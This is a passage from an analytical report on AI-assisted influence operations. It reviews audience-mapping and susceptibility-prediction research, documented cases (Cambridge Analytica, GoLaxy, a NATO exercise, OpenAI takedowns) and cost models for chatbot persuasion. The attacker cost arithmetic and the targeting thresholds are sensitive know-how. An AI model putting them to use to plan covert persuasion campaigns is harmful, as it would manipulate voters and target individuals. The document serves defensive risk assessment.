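| Twitter posts about a disputed Eurovision winner | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Votes in the U.S. Congress | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The result for members of Congress is weak evidence for the method, since a much simpler one also scored 0.99. Politicians vote with their parties on hundreds of bills, while most people hold mixed views and leave little record of them. All three tests also used topics that divide people into two camps.

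Knowing which side someone is on is different from knowing how they respond to influence. Li and colleagues argue that the map should also predict future positions, but they illustrate this with a plot of congressional votes and give no detailed results. The map locates committed supporters and opponents well because they share the most, but the people who are easiest to persuade may share too little for the map to place them.

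### Inferring values and predicting replies

Two INCAS-funded papers come closer to the aim of predicting responses. In *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 13,357 Twitter replies to 3,847 CNN headlines. The task was to predict each reply's tone (positive, negative or neutral) and strength of feeling from the user's profile and earlier posts. The best model got the tone right 68% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common answer. Without the user's earlier posts, its accuracy fell to 59%.

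In the second paper, *Decoding the Silent Majority*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) added inferred values. They had ChatGPT read each user's profile and posts and list values such as fairness, loyalty, tradition or security. They then linked users who shared a value, even if those users had no contact with each other. They trained a network model on these links, on who followed whom, and on who had replied to which headlines.

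| Information the model had | Tone predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 70.5% |
| Everything except inferred values | 66.8% |
| Everything, for users absent from the training data | 62.6% |
| Profile, posts and headline only, with ChatGPT predicting directly | 58.6% |

The inferred values raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, or about 38 more correct answers in a test of roughly 1,000 replies. This partly supports DARPA's hypothesis, but the experiment did not compare values with demographic traits. It also measured only whether the values improved the predictions. Checking whether ChatGPT had inferred people's values correctly would have required asking them. Today's language models are far more capable and may infer values better, but no model can infer a trait that a person's posts don't reveal.

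Mistakes in inferring people's traits affect the choice of who receives a message. Suppose a message moves people who hold a certain value by 15 pp and everyone else by 5 pp, and each group is half the population. If the tool assigns a quarter of each group to the other, the people it labels as responsive will move by an average of 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 12.5 pp and the rest by 7.5 pp, which shrinks the gap from 10 pp to 5 pp. Random mistakes like these don't change which group responds more, but systematic ones, such as misreading one community's sarcasm, could.

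The title's phrase "silent majority" needs careful reading too, because everyone in the data had replied to a headline at least once. The data therefore exclude people who read a message, believe it and say nothing. The model predicted the tone of replies with 71% accuracy for people who post rarely, whom the researchers call "lurkers".

Tone is also a poor guide to persuasion, since people can reply angrily without changing their minds or neutrally after changing them. The papers didn't measure anyone's beliefs before or after the headlines, so they can't show who was susceptible. Sun and colleagues present the forecasts mainly as a way to check, before publication, whether a message might cause conflict. In their first paper they also suggest automatically rewriting a message to get a positive response, and dividing a population by its predicted reaction to different issues. A public health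 agency or an influence operation could use either method.

### Simulated people and susceptibility

To measure susceptibility, researchers need to know what people believed before and after exposure. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used such data from an earlier experiment, in which 341 people rated how much they believed true or false statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. They then saw other participants' ratings and could change their own. The researchers gave 12 open-weight language models each participant's demographic details and personality scores, and told the models to answer as that person would.

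The best model's answers about initial beliefs had a correlation of 0.31 with those of the people it imitated. Squaring this gives about 0.1, so the simulated answers accounted for roughly a tenth of the differences between people in how strongly they believed a statement. The test mixed true and false statements, so it does not isolate belief in falsehoods, but it suggests that age, politics and personality are a weak basis for predicting whether a particular person will believe a particular claim.

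The models did no better at predicting who would change their mind, as their changes of belief correlated only weakly with those of the real participants. They also changed their answers more than people did. Among people, the correlation between distance from the others' average and movement towards it was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and around 0.5 for several of them. A campaign that tested a rumour on these models would probably overestimate how much people follow the crowd.

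The models' choices of whom to follow matched people's choices much more closely. Contact was also easier to predict than persuasion in the universal basic income experiment, where past conversations predicted who would hear the argument but not who would change their mind.

Better simulations may be possible. Proma and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers more random, which lowers their correlation with any one person's answers. Averaging several of the model's answers might raise that correlation. The open models they tested are also weaker than the best current ones. The quality of the information about each person probably matters more. Proma and colleagues cite an experiment in which Park and colleagues gave models transcripts of long interviews with about 1,000 people. Those models reproduced the people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two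 weeks later. Such interviews are hard to get from unwilling targets, but a chatbot company may hold similar information about its regular users.

A small research team can now run the "what if" simulations that INCAS excluded. *IO Factory* (2026) describes a simulated platform where an open-weight model plays 10,000 civilians. In some runs, another 1,000 simulated accounts carry out an influence campaign, such as one to raise trust in Russia, increase support for eating insects, or lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each design 13 times with and without the campaign and compared the results.

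That comparison isolates the campaign's effect on the simulated civilians. It doesn't show that real people would respond the same way. Adding more simulated civilians would not help, because they would all share the model's biases, such as conforming too readily if the model produces that behavior. The simulation could still be useful if it ranked messages in the right order but got the size of their effects wrong. Researchers would have to test the same messages on real people to check this.

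### Outputs about the campaign and outputs about the audience

These outputs differ in whether they stay useful after the campaign ends. A list of people who distrust their government and react to messages about pollution remains useful to anyone who wants to reach them, while a list of fake accounts loses most of its value once the platform removes the accounts.

| Output | What it describes | What it contains about ordinary people |
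|---|---|---|
| Posts that share a narrative | The campaign | Their posts, if they repeated the story |
| Coordinated accounts | The campaign | Little, apart from those flagged by mistake |
| Accounts that spread a narrative furthest | Both | Which real users pass it on, and to whom |
| Position on a belief map | The audience | Which side they are on, and how firmly |
| Inferred traits | The audience | Likely age, politics or values |
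| Links between traits and message features | The audience | Which kinds of message get a reaction from which group |
| Predicted susceptibility | The audience | Who is likely to believe a claim or change their mind |

Mapping a narrative can also reveal its audience. The MIT system starts with a hostile narrative, but its network includes genuine users who spread it, and an influence operation could target them again. The Illinois map places posts and people in the same space, so a defender who publishes the positions of posts also reveals something about the people who shared them. Safeguards therefore have to cover individual outputs, not just whole systems.

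Defenders can do much of their work knowing only a campaign's accounts and narratives. Platforms need the accounts to remove them, and fact-checkers need the narratives to answer them. To decide whom to warn, defenders need audience analysis, which is less accurate when it predicts more than which side a person is on. The tools find coordinated accounts and recognise conspiracy theories with F-scores of about 0.8 to 0.9, at least in favourable tests, while predictions of who will change their mind are barely related to who does. Obtaining all of such a system's output would tell an attacker much about who is talking and which side they are on, but little about whom the attacker could persuade.

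## Documented cases of audience analysis used for influence

Several organisations have analysed audiences for governments and also run, or offered to run, influence campaigns. Most information about them comes from leaked files, seized servers, sales material, and reports by an AI company that banned the operators. Nobody has published a study of any of these campaigns that used a control group, so their persuasive effects can't be compared with those measured in the experiments.

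### SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica

SCL Group, a London company, had run information operations around the world since the early 1990s. *Understanding Mass Influence* (Webb, Dowling and Farina, 2021), a case study for Australia's Department of Defence, describes a parent company with separate subsidiaries for defence, elections, social and commercial work. In December 2013 SCL added Cambridge Analytica, whose main purpose was to win American voters for the Republican Party. The firms were legally separate but shared staff and executives, and British investigators concluded that SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica were in practice one company.

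SCL sold audience analysis to defence and security clients. In 2014 the British defence ministry's research laboratory paid it £150,000 to assess how target audience analysis could help government communications, according to a Guardian report cited in LittleSis' *Contractee of Defence Science and Technology Laboratory UK (DSTL)*. In February 2017 the US State Department hired SCL to study how the Islamic State group (ISIS) recruited people. The Center for Public Integrity's *Cambridge Analytica parent hired by State Department to target terrorist propaganda* describes a $500,000 contract for "target audience research", which the department awarded without competing bids. A State Department spokesperson told Defense One (2018) that SCL's defence arm had already worked for other parts of the US government.

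The sequence matters, because people often tell this story as one of military methods turned on voters. The State Department contract began three months after the 2016 presidential election, so nothing SCL learned from it could have helped in that campaign. The older defence work could have, but Webb and colleagues found contradictory evidence on whether Cambridge Analytica had access to SCL's in-house method and database. The data behind its campaign work came from elsewhere. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reconstructed the process from seized computers, emails and interviews. In a letter to Parliament, ICO (2020) describes these steps:

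1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and it also collected data about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate.
2. Kogan used the quiz answers and people's "likes" to predict the personality of users and their friends.
3. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell the results to SCL Elections. The data eventually covered about 30 million registered American voters.
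4. SCL matched these people by name, birth date and location with voter files and consumer data that it had bought.
5. Its software then predicted each person's party loyalty and other attributes, and grouped similar people as possible audiences for political advertising.

Two groups of insiders made strong claims about the result. Bakir (2020), in *Psychological Operations in Digital Political Campaigns*, recounts that whistleblowers accused the company of psychological operations in elections across the world. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, had boasted that psychographic data let a campaign know which message to send to which kind of person before anyone wrote it. The Commissioner's findings are more modest:

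| Claim | What the ICO found |
|---|---|
| SCL held over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults | Probably an exaggeration. Holdings in 2015 ranged from 3,000 consumer data points on 100 million people to 10 psychographic ones on 30 million |
| The company had an unusually powerful way to predict people's traits | Mostly standard methods from free software libraries. Predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and some staff doubted them |
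| The Facebook-derived data helped to target voters in 2016 | Suspected for the US presidential election, but the ICO could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign used it |
| The same data helped the campaign for Brexit | Not possible, because the data that SCL received covered American voters |

The whistleblowers and Nix disagreed about whether the work was acceptable, but they all described it as powerful. That description strengthened both the whistleblowers' warnings and Nix's sales pitch, so their agreement is weak evidence that the work was effective. Bakir concludes that the company's targeting was a form of psychological operations. This conclusion rests on an assessment of deception and coercion, so it could be correct even if the targeting changed no votes.

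The ICO's letter has limits too. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) points out that the letter answered a parliamentary committee's questions and was not a full report, and that some news coverage wrongly treated it as clearing everyone involved. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused interviews. The ICO studied how the company handled data, not whether its advertisements changed votes. In later experiments by Simchon and colleagues, advertisements matched to personality had only a small advantage over mismatched ones, so a large effect seems unlikely.

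Campaigns could also find effective advertisements without personality profiles. According to Bakir, Donald Trump's digital campaign manager said that in 2016 the team typically tested 50,000 to 60,000 ad variations a day with Facebook's software, which picked those that got the most engagement. Like Nix's, this is a campaigner's own claim.

### GoLaxy and China's public sentiment industry

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, began by monitoring public opinion. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) traces its Public Opinion Monitoring System to 2009, when the company advertised it to governments and businesses as a way to spot and contain public anger, using the previous year's milk powder scandal as an example. The system was defensive only in that it protected officials from criticism, not in that it countered someone else's influence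 operation.

A large industry sells such systems in China. In 2016 the central government made officials at every level responsible for responding quickly to public opinion incidents, and courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now routinely buy monitoring. Many of the companies that sell monitoring also sell software for managing online commentators, which assigns tasks and talking points and tracks who posted what. Ohlberg explains that local authorities increasingly want Western platforms monitored too, because posts there can set off scandals in China.

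The evidence that GoLaxy works this way comes from 399 pages of internal documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, received a link to them from a colleague in April 2025. He and the political scientist Brett Benson later released them through the university as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab also analysed the files. Its findings, as reported in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), include a description of an "Intelligent Propaganda System" with four functions:

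- It follows political events, popular narratives and the stance of major accounts.
- It picks out important people. GoLaxy says it narrowed 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders.
- It writes and rewrites content for particular audiences.
- It publishes through hundreds of automated accounts made to look human.

The first two functions resemble what DARPA wanted from its INCAS programme, while the other two turn the analysis into a campaign.

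The documents contain more evidence of monitoring than of influence. They include a finished weekly report on Taiwan's online debate, based on 634,448 items from a single week before the January 2024 election. GoLaxy also held 170 detailed profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. The profiles list details such as party, career, education and religion, and a separate database records each political party's attitude to China. This information mostly covers people's backgrounds and political sides. A planned project would have come closer to identifying who might be persuadable, by sorting people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutral figures.

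Accounts differ on which Americans GoLaxy profiled. In a New York Times article reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, Goldstein and Benson describe profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The Record says the 117 were Republicans. But The Online Citizen refers to all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023, and to more than 4,000 political figures. Someone may have confused the number of the Congress with a number of people. All three accounts say GoLaxy collected data on American politicians, but they do not agree that it tried to influence any of them.

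How much GoLaxy had used its system is also disputed. Brett Goldstein and Benson call it operational and write that GoLaxy deployed it in Hong Kong in 2020 and again before Taiwan's 2024 election. They base this on the company's files, which include no examples of the conversations that its artificial personas supposedly hold. Some of the files appear to be a pitch to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so they would likely present the system as finished even if it wasn't.

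GoLaxy denies most of this. A representative said that the company provided business intelligence and had not built a bot network or psychological profiling tools aimed at individuals. The company also denied supporting activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan, collecting data to target US officials, and answering to any government agency. The Record reported that parts of GoLaxy's website, including a section on its government relationships, disappeared when the New York Times asked for comment. The deletions make it harder to believe that GoLaxy answers to no government agency, but they don't show that its propaganda system worked.

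The accounts are the best evidence of what GoLaxy had achieved. Doublethink Lab confidently linked only four to the company, based partly on the fact that GoLaxy engineers followed two of them. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage of development and did not yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating convincing personas on platforms such as Facebook and was short of money. It had data on most of Taiwan's population but few accounts to reach them with, so better audience analysis would not have solved its main problem.

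### A NATO exercise with soldiers as targets

Defenders have also deliberately taken the attacker's role. *Responding to Cognitive Security Challenges* (Bay, Bertolin and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers from NATO StratCom COE joined the team playing the enemy in an allied country's military exercise. They wanted to know how much they could learn about the soldiers from open sources and social media, and whether they could use that information to make soldiers neglect their duties or leave their positions. Preparation took three to four weeks.

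The researchers identified every member of certain units and found the exact locations of several battalions. When contacted directly, soldiers revealed more than was on their public profiles, including phone numbers and pictures of equipment. The team concludes that the information "enabled us to instil undesirable behaviour during the exercise".

However, for security reasons, the researchers did not disclose how many soldiers they contacted, how many complied or what those soldiers did. They also describe no control group. Some soldiers might have responded to the same approach from a stranger who knew nothing about them, so the published result can't show how much the personal data added.

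Facebook removed the researchers' imitations of an official army page within two hours and shut down their other pages after two weeks. The researchers then lost the audience they had gathered through advertisements, although their closed groups stayed up throughout. Like GoLaxy, they found it easier to collect information than to maintain a way to reach people.

The exercise is better evidence about finding and contacting particular people than about changing opinions. The targets were a small group whose employer and location were known, and the aim was to get them to act within days, which is a different task from changing a country's views on a policy.

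### Operators who asked ChatGPT for monitoring tools

OpenAI's reports on banned accounts describe operations while they are still running. By October 2025, the company had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, most of which used AI to improve existing tactics, according to KERO's *Evolution, not revolution*. Operators usually asked for content, but some also asked for help monitoring people.

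One user, possibly in China, asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media listening tool, supposedly for a government client. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI found requests to design such tools but no actual monitoring. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later case in which operators of a live influence operation, probably in China, generated comments and cartoons against American tariffs. They also asked ChatGPT for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

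The most extensive use of profiling came to light when a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), these reports described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. The operators seem to have relied mainly on open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, run on their own computers. One status report claimed that there were 300 operators in a single province.

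The same user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report that indicated the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI found matching posts, but most had no engagement, and no YouTube video in the campaign had more than four views.

Another group, also probably in China, profiled individuals to approach them. It drafted emails offering American state officials and policy analysts paid consulting work, and it gave ChatGPT screenshots of one person's LinkedIn page to tailor the invitation to that person's career. OpenAI could not tell whether the group had sent the emails and found no evidence that anybody replied.

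OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 and measures how far content spreads beyond where it started.

| Operation | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese comments against US tariffs | Comments, cartoons, design of a monitoring system | Category 1 |
| Chinese comments against US data centres | Comments, images, reports that planned to test topics and audiences on Facebook | Category 1 |
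| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Status reports; a campaign plan, which it refused | No overall rating; in one update, fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts had over 300 shares or comments |
| Russian fake research institute | Promotional posts, summaries of Telegram channels | Low end of Category 3 |
| "Rybar", a Russia-linked network | Batches of posts, proposals for campaigns in Africa | Top of Category 3 |
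| Russian commentary aimed at Africa | Articles and posts | Low end of Category 4 |
| Campaign for an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | Low end of Category 4 |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the fake research institute and reports that its typical posts got few views, though most of its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

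Among these seven cases, the operations interested in monitoring or audience testing reached the fewest people. The others reached more because they had large accounts or placed articles in established news outlets. This suggests that audience analysis cannot make up for poor distribution, but seven cases are too few to show that it is useless, especially since the Chinese and Russian operations differed in many other ways.

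One batch of posts from the Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The texts weren't identical, but differences in wording can hardly explain a gap of more than 2,600 times. The account determined the audience size, *N* in the formula for cost per point, before the wording could have any effect.

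### What the case records leave out

The Breakout Scale does not measure persuasion. The two operations in Category 4 reached it because news sites in Argentina and Africa published some of their articles. In the Argentine case, typical Facebook posts had fewer than ten reactions, and OpenAI does not report how many people read the articles or believed them.

An operation that reaches few people may still do harm. The Chinese status reports describe attacks on individual critics, including false accusations to employers and landlords, thousands of complaints about one dissident's posts on X, and hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. According to the reports, some dissidents had lost followers or given up. OpenAI could not confirm most of these effects, though X had restricted the account of the dissident targeted by the complaints. To intimidate one person, operators need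 to know where that person is vulnerable, but they don't need to persuade an audience. Profiles of individuals could therefore be dangerous even if they are useless for changing public opinion.

Much of the evidence also comes from people who had reason to exaggerate, because they were selling something or wanted to impress a superior. SCL exaggerated its data, GoLaxy was seeking support, and a Rybar user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients. The most ambitious of the related projects in Africa had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000, but OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. Another Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write marketing material about its own work, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Internal status reports may be no more reliable than advertisements,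 since the people who write them want to look successful.

Known cases are not a representative sample. Vendors have no reason to publish results when their targeting fails, and operations that nobody detects never enter the record. OpenAI sees only what people type into its own models. It learned about the Chinese police operations only because someone used its models to improve the writing in reports, while the profiling itself ran on models that OpenAI could not observe.

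OpenAI also has its own interests. Its June 2026 report covers campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself, so the company might be tempted to portray its critics as foreign agents. But OpenAI stresses that the operators exploited genuine local concerns and had little or no success, which makes its account more credible.

### Whether attackers took tools from defenders

None of these cases shows an attacker using a tool taken from a defender. SCL and GoLaxy each acted as both attacker and defender within one organisation or group of companies. The NATO researchers were defenders who had permission to act as attackers. The operators in OpenAI's reports asked for new tools, used general-purpose models or described systems they had built themselves.

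The clearest documented transfer of data from academic research to a campaign firm involved Kogan's app. Kogan told Facebook that the app's data was for research, and his company sold the resulting profiles to the firm. The ICO later found copies or derived data in personal email accounts, on several servers, at two universities and at another company, often with little security. The data's original purpose did little to limit where it went. A defender's file of inferred traits could spread in the same way, although none of these cases shows that happening.

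Australia's Department of Defence was developing its own information warfare capability when it commissioned the study by Webb and colleagues, partly to learn from Cambridge Analytica's strengths and weaknesses.

The lack of a documented theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because audience analysis leaves few traces. But attackers have easier sources. SCL bought its consumer data from commercial brokers and downloaded its algorithms for free. Romance scammers described in OpenAI's February 2026 report found Indonesian men with expensive tastes by buying social media ads with the keywords "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining".

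## Cost analysis: what an attacker gains from a defender's tool

An attacker who can buy audience data from a broker has little reason to steal a defender's tool unless the tool is cheaper or better. The tool's value to the attacker depends on the campaign's other costs. One published model covers the cost of writing propaganda, and another covers the cost of getting people to take it in.

### The cost of writing propaganda

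*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much language models could save an operation that writes short social media posts. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which works out to an average of about 44 cents per post. Musser compared this with the cost of paying people to check AI drafts.

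A person can check an AI draft *α* times as fast as they can write a post. But if only a share *p* of the drafts are usable, they have to check 1/*p* drafts for every post. Leaving aside the small cost of running the model, AI saves money when *α* is greater than 1/*p*. Suppose a post costs 40 cents to write, a person can check six drafts in the time it takes to write one post, and half the drafts are usable. Each post then takes two checks, which cost about 13 cents in total.

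Nobody had measured *α* for propaganda, so Musser used a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers. On average, AI became worthwhile once a quarter of its drafts were usable. With three-quarters usable, an operation would save about $3 million over 10 million posts (95% interval: $430,000 to $9.4 million).

These savings matter little now because current models write usable posts far more reliably. An operation that skips the checking pays only for running the model, which cost at most 2.4 cents per post even in 2023, by Musser's estimate.

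Musser estimates that spending $600 to adapt an open model would pay off after about 130,000 posts, compared with using a similarly good commercial model whose provider sometimes detects and blocks propagandists. Training a new model for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts. Building an audience map is also a fixed cost, so the value of a defender's map to an attacker depends on the size of the campaign.

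A defender's tool is worth only as much to an attacker as its advantage over the next best option. The same logic applies to the cost of being monitored. With no other model to use, propagandists could lose up to about $3.5 million over 10 million posts to monitoring by a commercial provider. If they could switch to an open model that worked 90% as well, monitoring would cost them less than $250,000. Some governments have made such a switch. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic banned the accounts behind several surveillance operations, but Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models.

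Musser's model covers only the cost of writing the posts. Maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than the writing, and the model does not estimate whether anybody reads the posts.

### The cost per persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of finding an audience in their analysis. They first compared chatbots with videos in two survey experiments. Among about 5,200 Americans, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. The second experiment used a newer model, three issues and ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again had no advantage.

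Both chatbots were early Claude models that typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments wrote about that many in each message, so a current system would probably do better.

The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta to see what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot. They estimated the cost of the other methods from market prices:

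| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey website Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

An effect of 5 pp means one additional supporter for every 20 conversations, so at $2.64 each, a supporter costs about $53. A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports the policy, not someone who changes their vote. The version that appeared in a journal in 2026 gives almost the same range, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

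The comparison strongly favors chatbots over advertisements. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of an advertisement's effect in the survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements and assumed 100% for chatbots. They also priced advertisements at $50 per thousand views, the figure political practitioners gave them, although Google's own data suggested $2.70 to $8.10.

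The result depends on these choices. At $50 per thousand views, advertisements are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if they retain more than about 2% of their survey effect. If they retain 14%, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter. At Google's prices, they cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if they retain only 1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate chatbots' effect, partly because participants recruited through Meta engaged less than those recruited through Prolific. Their figures show that chatbots could compete with advertising under favourable assumptions, but do not establish that chatbots are cheaper.

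The researchers also conclude that advertising is easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to win about 5,500 additional supporters, while a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000. They project that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would win 57,000, which they consider a possible upper limit because people are more likely to respond to a university than to other advertisers.

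The cost breakdown is more reliable than the comparison because it comes from money the researchers spent. A conversation with an unpaid participant recruited through Meta cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents went to running the chatbot and the rest to advertising. An operation that wants to save money therefore has to find a cheaper way to recruit people.

### When audience analysis pays for itself

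The formula for the cost per point in the opening section, *C* / (*N* × *e*), treats the cost of a campaign as a single sum. Separating the cost of audience analysis from the cost of each conversation gives:

cost per point = (*r* + *c*) / *e* + *F* / (*N* × *e*)

Here *r* is the cost of reaching one person, *c* the cost of the conversation, *e* the effect in percentage points, *F* the fixed cost of the analysis, and *N* the number of people who take part. The second term shrinks as *N* grows, and it is zero if the campaign does no analysis.

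The prices here are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy: $5 to reach and talk with each person, and $100,000 for the analysis. With an effect of 9 percentage points, each point costs $5 / 9, or about 56 cents, without the analysis.

If the analysis only improves the wording and adds 0.43 pp, the average gain from personalization in the 2025 experiments, the campaign pays $5*N* + $100,000 for 9.43*N* points. Its cost per point falls back to 56 cents at about 419,000 people, after it has spent $2.1 million on conversations, so only a larger campaign gains from the analysis.

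If the analysis instead halves the cost of each conversation, it saves $2.50 per person and pays for itself after 40,000 people. Other assumptions move both thresholds:

| Change to the example | Better wording pays off after | Cheaper conversations pay off after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 419,000 people | 40,000 people |
| Analysis costs $10,000 | 42,000 | 4,000 |
| A conversation costs $2.50 | 837,000 | 80,000 |
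| A conversation costs $50 | 42,000 | 4,000 |
| Better wording adds 3 pp | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Analysis cuts the cost of a conversation by only 10% | 419,000 | 200,000 |

A campaign gains more from better wording when each conversation is expensive. The 3 pp row allows for subjects that affect people personally, where personalization may add more than it did in the 2025 experiments.

Halving the cost of a conversation would be hard. If a text message costs 5 cents, which is also an assumed price, and 1% of recipients reply, each conversation costs $5. To halve that, the analysis would have to find people who reply twice as often. It would also have to find enough of them, because one conversation with each of 20,000 such people would save only $50,000 in total, which doesn't repay the $100,000.

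The people who reply most readily may also be harder to persuade, as politically engaged people usually are. If the analysis halves the cost of a conversation but the new audience moves by 4.5 pp instead of 9, the attacker still pays 56 cents per point and gains nothing from the analysis.

The cost per point also depends on when the effect is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it fell from 12.9 to 1.9 pp over about ten months. At $5 per person, that raises the cost per point from 39 cents to $2.63. The thresholds in the table stay the same if the gain from analysis fades as fast as the rest of the effect, but nobody has measured whether it does. A campaign that wants signatures or donations would have to count those instead of attitude change, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour.

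Records of how people responded to persuasion may be worth more than data on who they are. The reward model that chose among replies in the 2025 experiments was built from 56,283 conversations, which would cost about $135,000 to collect at Chen and colleagues' price of $2.39 per conversation on Prolific. In the example above, an attacker using the Llama models would recover that sum from the reward model's 2.3-percentage-point gain after reaching about 105,000 people. With personalization, the attacker would have to reach about four times as many people to recover a smaller sum.

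### What attackers can already buy

American campaigns can already buy much of what a defensive tool would offer. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts hired the company Convos to text voters with a chatbot that supported the liberal candidate. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the messages went to 1.1 million people and were aimed at voters identified as undecided. The candidate won easily, but without a control group we can't tell whether the chatbot helped.

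Just over 10,000 people replied, fewer than one in a hundred, even though the group had selected its recipients. Undecided voters may be easier to persuade, but they are not necessarily more willing to chat. Another company, Vector Political, had a similar result. In Javaid (2026), *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, one of its partners reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. The partner also says that 5 to 10% of people respond, so the company probably counts only longer exchanges as conversations or sends each person several texts.

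Javaid describes how these chatbots also collect data on what individual voters want from their representatives, which campaigns use to shape later messages. A campaign that can afford the texts therefore also gets some audience analysis. The data comes from people who have shown that they will reply, whereas a campaign using a map built from public posts has to guess who will.

Data brokers also sell contact details. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw bought the phone numbers of inactive Ohio voters from a broker and sent some of them a single text. About 5% of those texted updated their voter registration, compared with 4% of those not texted. At an assumed 5 cents per text, each additional update cost about $5. The brokered data was good enough to get people to act, though updating a registration is much easier than changing an opinion.

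A covert operation cannot buy all of this as easily as an open campaign can. It would have to pose as a legitimate customer or find a supplier that does little to vet its customers, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect online platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI improves. States can get around this by hiring private firms. Public contracts cited by Musser suggest that governments paid such firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020.

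### Arguments that defensive tools help attackers

A defensive tool can produce the same output as an attacker's, such as a list of groups that distrust their government. This overlap, which worries some people, means that an attacker could use the list, but it doesn't show that the list offers anything new (the first test in the opening section) or makes a campaign cheaper or more effective (the second). Age, region and political side are not new to anyone who can buy voter data, but measured responses to particular messages could pass both tests.

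A second worry is that the defender has already paid the fixed cost, so *F* falls to zero for the attacker and even a tiny improvement is worth having. This is true of software, which costs almost nothing to copy, but less true of a map, which covers one population and one set of issues and goes out of date. An attacker with a different target would still have to pay part of *F* to collect new data.

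A finished tool might still matter more than we would expect from its price, because propagandists do not always choose the cheapest method. Musser points out that fake images and videos were a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and became more common once easy-to-use tools appeared. Similarly, someone might use an audience map with a working interface even if they would never build one from a research paper.

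Small operators are often said to gain the most. How much an operator gains from a free copy depends on whether it would otherwise have paid for the analysis. If it would have, the copy saves it the price. If not, it gains whatever the analysis is worth to a campaign of its size. With the assumed prices from the example:

| | Small group | State |
|---|---|---|
| People who take part | 10,000 | 1 million |
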